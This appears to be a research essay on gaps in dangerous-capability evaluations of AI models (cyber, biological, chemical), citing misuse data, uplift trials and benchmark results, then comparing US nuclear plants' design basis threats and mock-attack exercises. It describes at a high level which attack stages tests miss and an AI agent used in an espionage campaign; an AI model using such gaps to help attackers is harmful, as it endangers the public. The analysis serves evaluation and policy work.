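Researchers have mapped both AI evaluations and real AI misuse onto tables of this kind. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, covers evaluations. The team studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, chose seven typical kinds of attack, looked for the bottlenecks in each, and selected 50 hacking challenges to test them. It found that existing evaluations paid a lot of attention to exploiting software flaws and often overlooked how attackers avoid detection, disguise their code and keep their access once they are in.

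The model tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is long out of date, but its results are still instructive. It succeeded on 6.25% of the exploitation tasks and 40% of the tasks about operating without getting caught. Evaluators who tested only exploitation would have seen only the category where it was weakest.

The team's own set is also uneven. Its table of representative techniques lists eight for exploitation and three for installation, the stage at which an attacker sets up lasting access to a system. Phishing is one of the seven kinds of attack, yet none of the three types of challenge the team describes is about deceiving a person. We would learn little about the fake request to HR from a test built from those challenges.

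*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) maps misuse by 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Its 13,873 observations include at least one for each of the 14 tactics then in ATT&CK. About 84% of the accounts used the AI model Claude for defence evasion. Rodriguez and colleagues had found that evaluations overlooked much the same area. Lateral movement, where an attacker inside a network moves from one machine to others, made up only 0.7% of observations and involved 54 accounts.

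Lateral movement was the best sign of a dangerous actor of any technique, but a team that set its priorities by frequency would put it last. The 54 accounts that used it had an average score of 56.4 on Anthropic's 100-point risk scale, against 46.8 for all accounts. Some of that link may come from how Anthropic designed the score. The data also cover only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so a technique may look rare only because Anthropic rarely sees it.

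The most dangerous actor in the data was the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, but several low-risk actors used more than 30 techniques. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The espionage group stood out because it had built a system in which an AI agent carried out one stage after another and decided what to do next, which ATT&CK had no entry for.

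I expect the same problem in AI evaluations. Evaluators could test a model on every technique in the table, one at a time, and never find out whether it can carry out 30 of them in sequence.

MITRE added AI-enabled techniques to ATT&CK in October 2026. Such gaps also occur outside AI. *Closing the Chain* (2025) mapped 106 reports on attacks through widely used software and had to write new techniques for events that fitted no existing one.

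### Why defenders use the table anyway

MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as a common language for defenders, and that is the best argument for it. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, has found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a box-ticking exercise. Most of the problems described above came to light only because there was a table to compare against. Because all three vendors used the same list, Virkud and colleagues could name the 53 techniques that no product covered. If every AI company drew up its own list of cyber tests, outsiders would struggle to notice that all the companies had skipped the same stage.

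This is a good reason to publish a coverage map, including its empty cells, but a much weaker reason to quote the percentage covered. Counting variants, as Feffer suggests, makes the percentage less misleading, but the eight variants in a score of 2/8 are only those already catalogued.

### Could biology have a comparable table?

Other fields can use the same kind of table. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* describes a MITRE framework that organises the tactics and techniques of fraudsters in much the same way. But fraud and hacking produce a constant supply of cases, while known biological attacks are rare. A biology table limited to techniques that investigators had repeatedly verified would therefore be nearly empty.

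ATLAS had a milder version of this problem. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises it for relying on documented attacks instead of looking ahead. But since September 2025, MITRE has labelled each ATLAS technique with the strength of the evidence behind it, and one label, "feasible", covers techniques that have worked in research. A biology table could use similar labels to separate what attackers have done from what experts think is possible. But its coverage percentages would be even less reliable than those in cybersecurity, because they would depend on how many speculative entries its compilers chose to include.

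Secrecy is a harder problem. MITRE can publish ATT&CK because attackers already use the techniques in it, but a detailed public table of biological techniques might teach someone something new. One compromise would be to publish only broad stages, such as acquiring, producing and releasing an agent, and to show the techniques within them only to vetted evaluators. The public could then see whether a company had skipped a whole stage, but not whether it had tested one technique within a stage or all of them.

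## Why do tests gather on the stages that are easiest to measure?

Even with a full list of an attack's stages, evaluators may test only a few, usually the ones that are quick to test and simple to score. Testing what is easy to measure instead of what matters most is called streetlight bias. The name comes from an old joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the dark and looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there. Evaluators usually have better reasons for where they look, but they can still miss the stages that matter most.

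### Why easy tests win

Automatic grading is one big reason tests gather on the stages that are easiest to measure. A program can mark thousands of multiple-choice answers, whereas an expert has to read and judge each written attack plan. Fixed questions also let testers compare models. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) found that benchmarks, which they defined as closed questions with automatic grading, were the only tests whose results outsiders could easily compare between companies and over time.

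Outsiders can also look at example questions from most benchmarks, while companies reveal much less about their other tests. In one trial, Anthropic set its threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%. That makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, and Ho and Berg could not tell whether they can because Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores.

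Time and staff were bigger obstacles than money for the largest laboratory trial so far. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), put its cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for one leading biology benchmark and $2.9 million for another. The trial took four people more than a year, and companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. A company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is enough time to rerun a benchmark but not to run an eight-week trial.

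The law and basic safety also limit how realistic a proxy task can be. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) ranks the qualities of a good laboratory task, with safety first and resemblance to a real threat third. It treats a task as unsuitable if a beginner's likely mistakes could produce anything hazardous, even when the correct procedure is harmless. This is the right order, but it makes tests less realistic as the stage gets more dangerous.

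### What the biology tests cover

In a report dated 13 June 2025, Ho and Berg reviewed the latest published evaluations from eight AI companies. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biorisk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The reviewers found no published biorisk evaluations from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. The percentages are only a rough guide to what each company relied on, because a short quiz and a two-day trial with human participants each count as one evaluation.

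Ho and Berg thought the most informative of the common benchmarks was the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, which measures how well a model can troubleshoot virology experiments. Many questions include an image, and the question writers aimed to test practical knowledge that is hard to find online. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used a format for this and similar tests in which the model sees between 4 and 10 statements and has to pick out every correct one. With five statements, a random guess would be right about 3% of the time.

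Expert virologists averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of them in early 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 *System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 47% in May 2026.

These results are impressive, but the test covers advice about a problem that an expert has already noticed and described. A novice may not notice the problem, or may leave out the detail that matters when asking for help. The other common benchmarks are further from real laboratory work. In one section of LAB-Bench, the model must find errors planted in published laboratory instructions, although a real attacker could look up the correct version. Ho and Berg compared many questions in a third benchmark, WMDP, to a science quiz.

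Companies also test planning with human participants. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a hypothetical bioweapon. Biodefence experts gave much higher marks to plans written with Claude Opus 4 than to plans written with only the internet, and found fewer critical mistakes in them. Anthropic calls such trials "imperfect proxies" because they leave out access to materials, hands-on skill and persistence.

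Setting the tests against the broad stages of an attack makes the gaps easier to see.

| Stage | How evaluators test it | What the tests leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Written plans that experts grade; questions about hazardous knowledge | Whether the person could carry out the plan |
| Acquisition | Written plans; design tasks on a computer | Getting materials and a working laboratory without anyone noticing |
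| Production | Questions about laboratory problems; a few trials with harmless substitutes | A whole project from start to finish |
| Release | None of the five automated biology tests that Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4.8 | The whole stage |

The chances of getting through independent stages multiply, as they do for the required steps in an attack tree. If a model doubled the chance of getting through planning and tripled the chance of getting through production, the whole attempt would be six times as likely to succeed, but evaluators who measured only planning would report a doubling.

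Ho and Berg treated a low benchmark score as good evidence that a model adds little risk, and a high score as ambiguous. They are right about low scores only if the benchmark covers knowledge that an attacker needs on every route. By mid-2025 this question was starting to matter less in practice, because models had outscored the experts on most public biology benchmarks.

Ho and Berg also considered two objections from people who doubt that AI adds much biological risk. One is that laboratory work depends on physical skills learned through practice. The other is that an attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up unnoticed. The companies' tests barely addressed either objection. Ho and Berg suspected that sceptics overrate physical skill, and noted that many people already have access to a laboratory. They concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence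 that AI could help amateurs make a bioweapon, but could not rule it out. They therefore thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

### What happened when novices went into a laboratory

The first laboratory trials were tiny. Anthropic ran one in 2024 with eight people and saw no sign of uplift. The tasks were fairly basic, and even the participants without Claude did surprisingly well, so the model had little room to help.

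Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The participants had about three days to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, the ChatGPT group's total rose to four. The paper gives the internet-only group's total as three but reports only one additional success, which would make two. Experts helped participants who got stuck. With groups this small, one person changes the success rate by 20 percentage points, and the researchers advise against treating the result as a statistical test.

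*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run at Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on biology. In September 2025, Anthropic announced that it was co-sponsoring a laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, together with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio. This is very probably that study, since the paper lists the Forum and Sentinel Bio as funders.

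The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no instructions for the work. Of these participants, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The other 76 could use only the internet. The five tasks were measuring small amounts of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The main outcome was how many people completed the cell, DNA and virus tasks.

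Only four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The trial is good evidence against a huge effect in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

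Other results leaned towards some uplift. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When all the tasks were pooled, success on a typical task was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with AI, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

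Most forecasters had expected a much larger effect. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong track records. Their median prediction was that 27% of people with AI would complete the three tasks. The virologists did worst, with a median of 40%. After learning the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. A change of that size seems about right for one inconclusive trial of one part of the problem.

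Zhang and colleagues meanwhile tested novices on biology tasks done at a computer, using models from about the same period. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so the size of the gap between their results means little. Still, streetlight bias made AI look more dangerous than it was in this case, because anyone who had seen only the computer results would probably have overestimated how much these models helped in a laboratory.

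AI models may have failed to uplift novices in the 2025 laboratory trial because a chatbot can't teach physical skills, or because the models gave bad advice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the first explanation. In support of the second, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found in the participants' conversations that the models often gave wrong advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the trial probably understates what a novice could do with a current model.

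Some newer evidence points that way. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports on work by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write feasible instructions for recreating a virus, and that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Writing feasible instructions is easier than following them, so the fivefold figure isn't directly comparable with Active Site's result.

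Laboratory trials also tend to test what is easiest to measure. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which removed most of the acquisition stage, and their participants did separate tasks instead of one continuous project. One co-author, writing for METR, points out that the trial directly addressed only one threat model, in which novices use AI to do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't. Trials with teams of experts would be considerably harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success is difficult to define when the task is to invent something new.

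### The missing chemical tests for Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic ran five automated biology tests on Claude Opus 4.8 before releasing it in May 2026. For biology, it skipped human trials and expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help out of a model. It also did no dedicated red-teaming for chemical weapons. Anthropic's reason was that Opus 4.8 was no more capable overall than an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had already been through more demanding tests.

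Specialists had found that Mythos Preview was good at pulling together chemical information from published research, which could save an attacker time, but made errors that would lead to failure. Opus 4.8 did no better than Mythos Preview overall on the automated biology tests or on an organic chemistry test, so Anthropic considered Opus 4.8's chemical risk "bounded" by the earlier findings.

This is a reasonable argument as far as ability goes. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, so a model that is weaker at most things is probably weaker at chemical weapons too. Repeating all the expert work for every model would use up specialists' time and often find nothing new. But scores don't always move together, even in Anthropic's results. Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview on one of nine general life-science tests and tied with it on another. Without a dedicated test, Anthropic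 can't know whether chemical weapons are another exception.

A less capable model can still pose more risk if more people can use it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations but released Opus 4.8 to the public, so the same chemical knowledge could do more harm in Opus 4.8. I think Anthropic's monitoring and its filters for chemical weapons content therefore matter more to the safety of the release than the comparison with Mythos Preview does.

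The biology results also show that automatic grading can be wrong. One test checks whether a model can design DNA that gets past the screening at companies that make it to order. The grading program passed Opus 4.8 on seven of ten attempts at different targets and Mythos Preview on none. Anthropic concluded that the program had wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview, and it does not rely on this test to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The mistake stood out because the weaker model had scored higher. If Anthropic had tested only Mythos Preview, it could easily have taken the zero as evidence that the model lacked this ability.

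### Hacking challenges and whole operations

Many cybersecurity tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A program can check the answer instantly. Real operations are longer and messier. Evaluators imitate them with cyber ranges, simulated networks where an AI agent has to find and complete a whole chain of steps.

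Strong models can do very well on capture-the-flag tasks and much less well on tests of whole operations. Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that Mythos Preview had nearly maxed out Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. On CyScenarioBench, which tests operations from start to finish, it completed only 29.2% of its runs, and Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark completed none. Mythos Preview finished "Cooling Tower", one of the UK institute's cyber ranges, in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten.

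The easier tests also hid differences between models. Some commentators argued that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI traced this view partly to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly to benchmarks on which both models already scored close to the maximum. The gap became clear on harder tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* likewise reports "continued improvement" on capture-the-flag challenges but "significant improvement" on multi-step attacks.

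Cyber benchmarks similarly focus more on exploiting software flaws than on finding them. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a flaw. The combined results put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI found no benchmark for detecting flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models.

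Epoch AI had to use indirect evidence to judge how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, so the increase could simply reflect more searching. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was clearly a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them was uncertain and might lie mostly in raising fewer false alarms.

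In the payroll example, the model helped only with finding a flaw, and most of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection could miss that kind of help. None of their descriptions mentions deceiving a person, so the benchmarks would also miss a model that was very good at writing fake requests to HR. Cyber ranges are a big improvement on separate challenges, but their designers still choose which routes exist.

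### When is it reasonable to test the easy part?

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) gives ease of measurement as a reason for choosing a test. It sets a threshold for AI that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only AI research, partly because it is "more tractable to assess" than the other fields.

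Anthropic has two better reasons for focusing on AI research than ease of measurement, which would be streetlight bias on its own. AI research probably suits the strengths of current models, so trouble may appear there first. Faster AI research could also produce better models, which could then speed up work in all the other fields. AI research would therefore deserve early attention even if it were hard to measure.

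Anthropic's working threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. No simple benchmark measures this, and Anthropic says it may make sense to add earlier thresholds that are easier to test.

The choice becomes a problem if anyone treats a good result on a test of AI research as reassurance about weapons development. A model could be mediocre at AI research and still speed up another field, for example by helping people use specialised software. Ho and Berg raise the possibility that biological design tools, which are separate from chatbots, could do more than chatbots to increase the worst possible harms, and a test of AI research would not detect that.

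Biology benchmarks used to be a sensible place to start for similar reasons. While models knew less than experts, a low score was quick to obtain and fairly convincing evidence that they could not give expert advice. Once models had overtaken the experts, more such questions added little, and evaluators needed to know what people could do with the advice.

The co-author writing for METR proposes a compromise in which companies keep running benchmarks on every model and researchers run laboratory trials about twice a year to check what the benchmark scores mean. The gap between trials is acceptable only if a company can strengthen its safeguards after a worrying result. It can do that for a model that runs on its own servers, but not for one whose weights people have already downloaded.

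## What happened when nuclear security was built around a defined attacker?

Planners can avoid testing only the easy stages by first agreeing on whom they need to stop, then testing the whole defence against that attacker. US nuclear power plants have worked this way since the late 1970s, using a design basis threat, the defined adversary a nuclear site must be able to defend itself against. This has made the plants better protected, but mainly against attacks that resemble the description.

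### What a design basis threat specifies

The main elements of the design basis threat are the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics, according to *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The threat also includes the largest vehicle bomb a plant must withstand, attacks from the water and help from an insider. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial plants, publishes a general version and keeps the details secret.

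Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff review intelligence on terrorism and recommend changes to the defined attacker. The agency's commissioners then decide by majority vote. The Department of Energy defines a separate attacker for its own sites, some of which hold nuclear weapons.

Each plant's owner then writes a security plan for stopping the defined attacker. Once NRC approves the plan, the owner hires private guards and builds the defences. When NRC increased the size of the assumed bomb in 2003, the four plants that GAO visited added a second ring of vehicle barriers farther out. To defend against more attackers, they installed more cameras, fences and bullet-resistant posts, and put more guards on duty.

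The NRC tests plant security with mock attacks called force-on-force exercises. A trained team with laser training weapons tries to reach a "target set", the smallest group of equipment it would need to destroy or disable to cause a release of radiation. This is the same idea as a minimal cut set in a fault tree. The team has to stay within the numbers, weapons and tactics in the design basis threat.

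Engineers use a similar term, "design-basis accident", for a serious failure that a plant must be built to withstand, such as a burst cooling pipe. In both cases, someone decides how severe an event the plant must be ready for. But an attacker can learn what a plant has prepared for and attack in a different way. This is a good reason to keep the details of the defined threat secret, although secrecy also makes it hard for the public to judge whether the threat is realistic.

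### Twenty-one months with an obsolete threat

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials at the Department of Energy quickly realised that their 1999 design basis threat was obsolete. It assumed smaller groups of terrorists, smaller vehicle bombs and less ambition to cause mass casualties than the attacks suggested. The department still took 21 months to replace it.

*Nuclear Security* (Nazzaro 2004), GAO's testimony to Congress, gave several reasons for the delay. The intelligence agencies delivered their estimate of the threat in January 2003, about nine months late. The department's review process depended on consensus, and officials argued over the size of the threat and the cost of meeting it. Some called the result the "funding basis threat", meaning the largest threat the department could afford to meet.

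Throughout this period, the sites only had to defend against the attacker defined in 1999. Even after the new definition came out in May 2003, many sites initially assumed that inspectors would hold them to the old one until late 2006.

The new threat was larger than the old one but, in most cases, smaller than the intelligence agencies' estimate. It came close only for sites and operations that handled nuclear weapons, where it approached the lower end of the estimate's range. Department officials defended the difference by saying that terrorists would find it harder to operate in the United States than in some other countries, and that the estimate covered the next ten years while theirs covered five. Both arguments concern attackers rather than budgets. But the 2003 estimate, unlike the previous one, did not distinguish between the size of threats at home and abroad.

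The department also defined some harms too narrowly. Its test for radiological sabotage used the immediate radiation dose people would receive. According to Nazzaro, a worst-case release at one site would pose no immediate health problem to the public but could increase cancer deaths over decades and affect whether people could live within tens of miles of the site. For chemical sabotage, the department told sites to meet "industry standards", which did not exist.

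### How NRC chose its attacker

The NRC took nearly as long to revise its own design basis threat, issuing the new version in April 2003. Its staff used a sensible method, starting with weapons and tactics that terrorists had actually used and screening out any that a foreign army was more likely to use. For each remaining weapon or tactic, they asked what kind of group had used it, how often and in what kind of country, and how well guarded the targets were.

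The people who defined the attacker had very little intelligence about attacks on nuclear plants, so they still had to rely heavily on judgment. They chose a number of attackers within the size range of most known terrorist cells. They considered a larger number but thought the authorities would be more likely to discover a bigger group before it struck. They also judged that several cells working together, as on 11 September, would not necessarily attack the same plant. They left out infiltration by air because terrorists had rarely used it against fixed sites.

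In January 2003, the staff sent a draft to the nuclear industry, other federal agencies and state governments. The industry's main lobbying group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, objected to several elements, and the final version differed from the draft in several places.

| Element | Staff's change after industry comment | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | None reported | Accepted the staff's number |
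| Vehicle bomb | Reduced to the size the industry proposed | Accepted the reduced size |
| Weapons | Several removed | Two more removed |
| Violent insider | Kept despite industry objections | Kept, but allowed staff screening to count as reducing the likelihood |
| Weight each attacker carries | None reported | Reduced |

Some of the industry's objections were about the threat itself. For example, it argued that a very large vehicle bomb was improbable and that the police would probably detect one. Other objections were about the plants. Some sites lacked the land to place barriers far enough away, and defending against one of the weapons would have initially cost $1 million to $7 million per site. Limits on land and money are good reasons to discuss who should pay or whether a site needs an exemption, but they are not evidence of what terrorists might bring.

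One commissioner proposed keeping the larger bomb in the defined threat and exempting sites that lacked the land to protect against it. The exemptions would have recorded which plants could not meet the threat, whereas reducing the bomb's size for every plant left no record of the shortfall.

GAO considered NRC's process "generally logical and well defined". But the staff had made changes the industry wanted even though the intelligence had not changed, which made it appear that NRC had based them on what the industry found reasonable to defend against. NRC officials said the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable. GAO did not establish that the industry had dictated the changes, but its criticism doesn't depend on that, because when the same people assess the threat and negotiate with those who must pay for the defences, an outsider can't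 tell whether a change came from the assessment or the negotiation.

GAO also criticised the commissioners for removing the two weapons without agreed criteria. The staff had strong intelligence for including them, but the memo announcing the decision did not explain the removal. One commissioner thought the weapons belonged to an enemy of the United States, and another wanted to know whether private guards could reasonably defend against them. A third voted to keep them, partly because he thought defending against one of them was affordable.

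GAO recommended that a separate office handle industry comments and that the commissioners write down what makes a threat unreasonable for private guards. NRC neither agreed nor disagreed. It said it had consulted the industry during the analysis only to save time after 2001, and had since gone back to consulting it once the analysis was finished. It also argued that detailed criteria would restrict the commissioners, who already explained their decisions in their voting records.

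### Did NRC fit the threat to the guards?

Critics made the stronger charge that NRC had based the threat on what guards could handle. In a letter to NRC's chairman, the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, quoted the agency's description of the threat as including only what "a private guard force could reasonably be expected" to protect against. POGO pointed out that private guards also protected the Department of Energy's weapons sites, where they had to prepare for a threat more than three times as large.

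NRC was open about this limit. Its 2003 announcement, quoted in Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, described the new version as the "largest reasonable threat" that private guards should have to face under existing law. The commissioners held that private guards cannot defend against everything and that the government is responsible for the rest. NRC also rejected comparisons with weapons sites, because a stolen weapon could do far more harm than sabotage at a power plant and because thieves, unlike suicidal saboteurs, have to escape.

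That is a fair answer to POGO's comparison, but it doesn't explain why, as GAO found, NRC's requirements were generally less rigorous than the department's even for sites at risk of the same kind of sabotage. The critics were also right that the name is misleading, because readers would expect a "threat" to describe what attackers might do, and this one also includes a decision about how much of the defense is the plant's responsibility.

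In 2005, Congress ordered NRC to revise its definition of the threat again and consider 12 factors, including attackers with detailed knowledge of a plant. The resulting rule, which took effect in April 2007, covered attackers who could work in one or more teams, enter at several points, arrive by water, and combine a vehicle bomb with another assault. *Protecting Our Nation*, a 2015 NRC brochure, gives the later public wording, which covers a single group at one entrance, several groups at several entrances, and individuals entering separately. Adding plausible changes of plan in this way is a good way to make a scenario less over-specified, because the scenario remains definite enough to test.

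The rule still left out attacks from the air. The NRC argued that defending against aircraft was a job for the military and other federal bodies, and that plants already had to limit the damage from a crash. In January 2009, NRC staff proposed adding more attacker capabilities to the secret part of the threat definition. The proposal failed on a 2–2 vote, according to news reports cited by the Congressional Research Service.

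### What the mock attacks found

Mock attacks have repeatedly exposed weaknesses that a review of written plans could have missed. By 1998, NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and at 27 of those 57 the attackers simulated enough damage to cause a meltdown. These figures come from *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026), written by a long-standing critic of NRC at the Union of Concerned Scientists. The owners had strengthened their defences before the tests, so everyday security may have been worse. NRC ended the programme that summer, then reinstated it after staff who objected went to the press.

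Plants later did much better. Lyman puts the recent failure rate at about 5–10% a year. In 2012, one of the NRC's exercises ended with simulated damage to a complete target set, and 11 of the 23 inspections found deficiencies, most of them minor.

GAO's staff watched three inspections at two plants in 2004 and 2005. At the first inspection of one plant, attackers got into the protected area in all three exercises. They reached their targets in two, although it was unclear whether guards had already stopped them. In two of the exercises, once guards had accounted for as many attackers as the design basis threat specified, they left their outer posts and stopped covering a gap the attackers had made in the perimeter.

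The guards had learned the test, and their decision made sense if a real group would be the size the document specified, but a real group could have included one more person. The exercise did its job, in that the plant spent $37 million on improvements over the next six months and then passed a second inspection. But that inspection used the same defined attacker, so it could show only that the plant was ready for that attacker.

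The exercises were also more predictable than a real attack. NRC gave plants 8 to 12 weeks' notice, followed the same schedule of day and night attacks each time GAO watched, and usually began the attack soon after the agreed window opened. During a safety check before one exercise, an employee made gestures that may have revealed the targets to the guards. Exercises ended as soon as the guards stopped the attackers, so a plant with strong outer defences might never have its inner ones tested.

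The NRC had recently approved exercises that went beyond the design basis threat, but only for plants that clearly defeated their first two mock attacks and volunteered for a harder one. Such exercises could show how quickly a defence fails when the assumptions about the attacker are slightly wrong. Because they were voluntary, some plants' defences would never be tested this way.

GAO concluded that a plant's ability to defend itself was "essentially limited" by how closely an attack resembled the design basis threat. It therefore urged NRC and the plants to keep working with other authorities on how to respond to larger attacks.

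### Who deals with everyone else?

The oldest way to deal with attackers outside the defined threat is to leave them to the state. Since 1967, US rules have not required nuclear plants to defend against an "enemy of the United States". NRC officials told GAO that the original concern was a Cuban attack on a plant in Florida. The exemption covers foreign governments and any "other person", and after 2001 it became difficult to say whether plants or the state had to defend against a well-equipped terrorist group. The commissioners asked their lawyers for a paper on the factors that should decide this, but never approved a definition.

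Making the state responsible doesn't ensure that help will arrive in time. The other arrangement covers what the plant would do after an attack or accident had caused severe damage. In 2002, the NRC ordered plants to prepare for large fires and explosions from any cause, including an aircraft crash. A 2009 rule turned this order into a general requirement that plants maintain or restore cooling and containment after losing large areas of the site.

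The 2011 Fukushima disaster showed that a reactor could release radiation after losing its cooling for hours, without any attacker. The NRC responded with new orders to US plants. Its *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) turned those orders into a permanent rule, section 50.155 of the federal nuclear regulations. Plants now need strategies for keeping the reactor and spent fuel cool, including arrangements for outside help that can continue indefinitely. The current text in the eCFR, the government's online collection of regulations, also requires plants to cope with losing large areas to explosions or fire.

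These rules work even if nobody predicted the attack, because many routes to a large radioactive release involve losing the same few functions. A pump that restores cooling is useful whether a flood, an aircraft or a saboteur disabled the original. But someone still has to reach the pump and operate it, which may be impossible during an attack. Critics also consider the measures too weak for an aircraft crash, and the NRC required only new reactors to include design features against one. The rules are therefore a second line of defence and don't replace planning for attackers.

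### The changes NRC made and proposed in 2026

On 3 April 2026, the NRC's commissioners voted to phase out agency-led mock attacks by 2028. Plants will run the exercises while the NRC observes. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the NRC will still choose the target, but plants will help plan the attack. The NRC will also stop labelling results "effective" or "ineffective".

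Jeremy Groom, acting head of NRC's reactor office, argued that the attacks should become more realistic because plant staff know their own buildings best. He also argued that removing the labels would encourage both sides to learn instead of trying to win. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says that inspectors will look at a plant's overall security instead of a list of separate requirements, using about half the previous resources.

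Moving away from a checklist could help, and a defender who fears a bad grade has a reason to make the test easy. But a plant could share its local knowledge without running its own test. Lyman objects that when the NRC supplied the attackers and chose the scenarios, the plant had fewer chances to tilt the exercise in its favour. Without grades, it will also be harder to count failures, as Lyman could for the 1990s.

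In June, NRC proposed a broader change to its security rules. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would keep the design basis threat but remove many requirements that now apply to every plant, including the minimum of ten armed responders. Plants would have more freedom to decide how to meet the security objective, an example of goal-based regulation. With NRC's approval, they could rely entirely on police or other outside forces for an armed response. NRC extended the comment period in July.

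The proposal would also change the harm that plants must prevent. The current rule names serious damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel. The new one would cover radioactive releases from any source, but only above a set radiation dose. This would suit new reactors that have no conventional core. The Union of Concerned Scientists objects, in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), that guards would no longer have to prevent some attacks that caused severe damage and released more radiation than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC notes that existing plants would comply if they continued to prevent core damage, but this doesn't answer the objection, because the new rule would not require them to.

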